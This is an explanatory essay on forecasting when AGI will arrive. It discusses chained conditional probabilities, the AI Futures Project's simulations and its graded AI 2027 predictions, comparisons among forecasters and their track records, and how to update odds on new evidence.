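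The most serious mistake is to treat the steps as independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI is fairly easy, in which case each of four steps has a 90% chance of success, and a 50% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 40% chance. The average for each step is 65%, and multiplying the four averages together gives 18%. But the correct probability is half of 0.9⁴ plus half of 0.4⁴, which is 34%. Success at one step is evidence that AGI is fairly easy, so it should raise the probabilities given to later steps.

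The words "if the earlier steps succeed" account for this in principle, but people forget to imagine the world those words describe. Someone judging whether a developer will be ready should picture a world in which researchers have already found the missing methods, perhaps because AI does most of the research, rather than the world of December 2026.

A single chain also leaves out other routes to AGI. The four steps describe an established developer training a larger model, but someone might discover an algorithm that needs far less compute, or reach AGI by post-training an existing model. If those routes have a combined 10% chance of success and are independent of the main one, the estimate rises from 34% to 41%.

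Long chains can also produce totals that are too low, because people hesitate to give a step a probability as high as 95% even when it is right. In the ten-step project described earlier, raising every step from 80% to 95% raises the total from 11% to 60%. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him about even odds at each, for a total of roughly 2%. After Trump had survived four of them, the same method implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

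The equation is still correct, and the opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Someone who lists 20 independent routes to AGI and gives each a 5% chance of success will get a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, mainly because they listed so many routes.

### An estimate of less than 1%

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 by multiplying ten conditional probabilities, which ranged from 16% to 95%. They gave a 60% chance to finding the algorithms in time, 40% to finding a fast enough way to train them, and 16% to running costs falling far enough to compete with a worker at $25 an hour. Those three multiply to 3.8%, and the other seven, which average about 72%, reduce the result to 0.4%.

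This figure differs from other forecasts partly because the paper defines AGI more strictly. Leaving out the 16% probability for the cost step raises the result to 2.5%.

Paul Christiano objected in the online discussion that a better result on one step can make up for a worse result on another. If algorithms turn out to be more efficient than the brain, for instance, the hardware doesn't have to be as good. He compared the paper's approach to estimating how often the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring all five to be above average. That method gives a chance of 1 in 32, although the sum is above average half the time.

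Sanders replied that each probability already assumed success at the earlier steps and would otherwise have been far lower. He also thought that people who were sure of AGI were the overconfident ones, since his low combined probability came from being unsure about every step.

That reply covers dependence between the steps but not trade-offs between them. A forecast that made a certain amount of compute a required step could have failed to predict Anthropic's record-setting models of 2026, which used far less compute than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

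### Simulating the whole process

The AI Futures Project simulates how AI development might unfold instead of using a fixed chain of steps. Its model has a range for each uncertain quantity, such as the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. Each simulation draws one value from every range and calculates one possible future. In that future, growing compute and research produce better AI, which automates coding and later the choice of what to research. This speeds up research, which improves the AI further. The probability of reaching a milestone by a certain date is the share of simulated futures that reach it by then.

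This accounts well for dependence between milestones, because a value that brings one milestone forward usually brings the later ones forward too. But the result depends on the ranges, and some of those are mostly judgement. The original version used METR's time horizons to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive, although nobody knows which horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any does.

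In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set that date. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up their software engineers. They also gave a simplified version of the uplift method:

1. AI currently makes engineers 2 times as fast, which is 1 more than no speed-up at all.
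2. That excess doubles every five months.
3. An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, so the excess has to reach 19.
4. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

These are Daniel Kokotajlo's central values, and the first, the uplift in August, is hard to measure. The top of the range in a METR experiment was 1.2, though METR thinks the experiment understated the effect. If the August uplift was only 1.2, the date becomes May 2029. If it was 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, the date becomes September 2027.

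The three ways of setting the date gave similar answers, which the authors found somewhat encouraging, but their own forecasts differed widely. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of not arriving until after October 2070.

### What changed in November 2026

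Three months later, all the authors thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues took to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

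They then estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extending Anthropic's records of how much research AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of labour uplift gave mid-2028.

They also kept only the simulated futures with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because that implied slower growth than in most of the futures they had kept.

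These results don't confirm one another as much as they seem to, because most of them rely on data about Anthropic. Discarding every future that doesn't match also treats a rough measurement as exact. Suppose 40 of 1,000 simulated futures have a speed-up of 1.7 and the other 960 have one of 1.2. Suppose also that METR's methods would give 1.7 in half of the fast futures and a tenth of the slow ones. A measurement of 1.7 would then fit 20 fast futures and 96 slow ones, so the chance of being in a fast one would be only 17%.

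Those error rates are invented, and the model's 4% may have been too low to begin with. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model had not predicted the speed-up but reached no firm conclusion. METR's finding is a good reason to expect AGI sooner, but it is a weaker reason to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 for anyone who, in August, had a median forecast of 2030 for an Automated Coder.

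### How the group's dates have moved

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which AI progresses from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year when much of the probability is spread over many later years. If a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and the remaining 45% to later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2029.

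At the end of 2025 the group moved its dates later. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous one, largely because the authors now expected less help from AI before that point. The dates then moved earlier again:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
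|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. After seeing METR's revised tasks and newer models, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. On a plain extrapolation from that model's one-hour horizon, the faster doubling brings the date forward by about 19 months. The lower requirement, which is based on his impression of that one model, brings it forward by about another six, roughly a quarter of the total shift.

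Revising a forecast, whether earlier or later, is better than defending an old one. But when the median moves by more than a year in a few months, the latest date is provisional too.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario's authors have checked its numerical predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace during 2025. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and the group put it at 70–90% in August.

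The events that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65% of the pace, and from about August 2027 to the end of 2028 at 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, and when they adjusted for this in February, they got a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The overall grade combines very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. AI's estimated effect on the speed of research was also below the prediction, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

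The result also depends on the choice of comparison and the method of averaging. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75% for 2025. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

This is a good record for such a detailed forecast, and most of its descriptions of 2025 also held up. But its boldest claims are about what happens once AI does most of the research, and no result from 2025 could test those.

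### Other current forecasts

Other forecasters disagree by more than 20 years. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the AI Futures Project with LEAP and the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*. LEAP is a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) covers the forecasting group Sentinel. Metaculus combines the predictions of about 1,900 users of its website.

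| Forecaster | What they forecast | Made | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report* | AGI, with no definition | October 2026 | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | November 2026 | About 2028 (previously 2031) |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI better than humans at essentially everything | January 2026 | Within a few years |
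| Metaculus users | One system that passes a set of tests, including a long conversation and a robotics task | 2026 | Median of November 2030 |
| AI researchers | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2023 | Median of 2047 |
| LEAP panel | AI that beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times a person's cost | April–May 2026 | Median of 2050 |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | AGI from the leading companies' current work | 2025 | Less than 4% by 2030 |

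Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that the first general AI system would arrive by March 2028 and a 50% chance that it would arrive by November 2030, which implies roughly 40% by the end of 2029. Their milestone is harder to reach than AGI as defined here in that it includes robotics, but it may be easier in other ways, because a system could pass the tests without being able to do most jobs. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question on a play-money betting site, describes the conversation test as lasting two hours, with human judges who try to expose the machine.

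That copy used the same criteria but had an expected date of 2036. Its figure is an average, so a small chance of very late dates makes it later, and few people had traded on it. The Metaculus median for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) has also been unstable. It moved from April 2030 in early 2025 to October 2033 by October 2025, then back to 2030. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later and then earlier over much the same period, so the crowd and the specialists were probably reacting to the same news.

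The survey of AI researchers is the oldest forecast in the table and predates reasoning models. Sarma and colleagues report that its median date was already 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. LEAP's forecast is harder to dismiss as out of date, since the panel answered in spring 2026. LEAP's definition is demanding, but its requirements on cost and expertise can hardly account for a 20-year difference.

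In criticizing the *State of AI Report*, Lee says that nobody can grade "AGI 2027" without a definition. The report does grade itself strictly on other matters, counting two of its ten predictions for the previous year as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

### Who makes the forecasts

Company leaders know the most about unreleased models, but they also have the strongest reason to sound confident, because they need investors to pay for the next training run. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

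Anthropic forecast "powerful AI", roughly a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance but praised the company for making a prediction at all. Only a few months remain for the forecast to come true.

Financial interest can't explain every early date. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause, so it gains nothing from attracting investment, although an urgent forecast supports its case for a pause. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join AI companies or spend their time forecasting it, so a survey of these employees and forecasters would lean towards early dates even if everyone answered honestly.

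Selection can also push forecasts toward later dates. Superforecasters earn that title mostly on questions about politics and economics, where expecting little change usually works, and many academic researchers don't see what the leading companies are building. Sceptics also have reputations to protect, though some will risk money. One commenter on a forum post about *AI 2027* offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. Such bets are weaker evidence than bets on an election, because someone who expects AGI to upend the economy may not care about collecting the winnings.

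### Who has been right so far

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress in the last two years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

| Forecast | What was predicted | What happened |
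|---|---|---|
| Todd on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters on METR's 80% time horizon | Three hours by the end of 2026 | Three hours by April 2026 |
| Superforecasters on the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers on solving a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

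The researchers made the last of these forecasts in December 2024, and their date was 28 years too late for something that happened less than two years later. That is a good reason to doubt distant dates from similar surveys. Their dates for AGI may not be off by as much, because mathematics suits current training methods unusually well. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little visible effect on employment and economic output by now.

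Company leaders predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd suggests that readers who took "in six months" to mean 6 to 18 months would have done well. Applying the same ratio to a two-year forecast gives two to six years, or 2028 to 2032. But the rule comes from short-range predictions, and errors about AGI could be much larger.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. As of September, it had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as wrong. These included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd treats it as a modest error. The site also picks the most publicized predictions, which are seldom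 the most careful.

Older forecasts are a reason not to be confident in early dates. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who wrote in 1965 that machines would do any work a man can do within 20 years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years. Both men knew the field as well as anyone and were still wrong by decades, though neither had anything like today's systems to extrapolate from. Because the archive collects only failures, it can't show how often such forecasts fail.

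Together, these records support moving the survey dates earlier and the company leaders' dates later. They are much less useful for choosing between 2028 and 2035, because no forecast of AGI has come true yet.

### How much one new result should change a forecast

A forecaster who has settled on a probability needs a way to respond to the next surprising model or disappointing release. The standard method uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

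new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if AGI arrives before 2030 / chance of the result if it doesn't)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI before 2030 a 30% chance, or odds of 0.43. A test due by the end of 2027 will show whether AI can complete most of a set of month-long projects outside software. The forecaster thinks a pass has a 60% chance if AGI is coming before 2030 and a 30% chance if it isn't. A pass would double the odds to 0.86, a probability of 46%. A failure would multiply the original odds by 0.4/0.7, lowering the probability to 20%.

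It is best to write down both chances before the result arrives. Otherwise a pass will seem to prove that AGI is near, and a failure will seem like a minor delay. If a forecaster would raise the probability after a pass but leave it unchanged after a failure, either the original figure was too low or one of the two reactions is wrong.

Impressive results should often change the probability only slightly, because they were likely whether or not AGI is near. If a new record on a programming test had a 95% chance of happening with AGI near and an 85% chance otherwise, seeing it would raise a 30% probability that AGI is near to only 32%.

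A result is also evidence mainly about the kind of work it measures. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a prediction that AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check would be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. It turned out to be around 20 times as long. The author then expected faster progress, but noted that horizons on AI companies' ordinary internal tasks were still only a third to a half as long as on METR's. The unexpectedly long horizon on easily checked software is only weak evidence about jobs in which nobody can check the work quickly.

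Each piece of evidence should count only once. In November 2026, soon after METR's report on Anthropic, Sentinel and the AI Futures Project both published forecasts with earlier dates. A forecaster who has already raised the probability because of that report should raise it again in response to these forecasts only if the two groups had other reasons for changing their dates.
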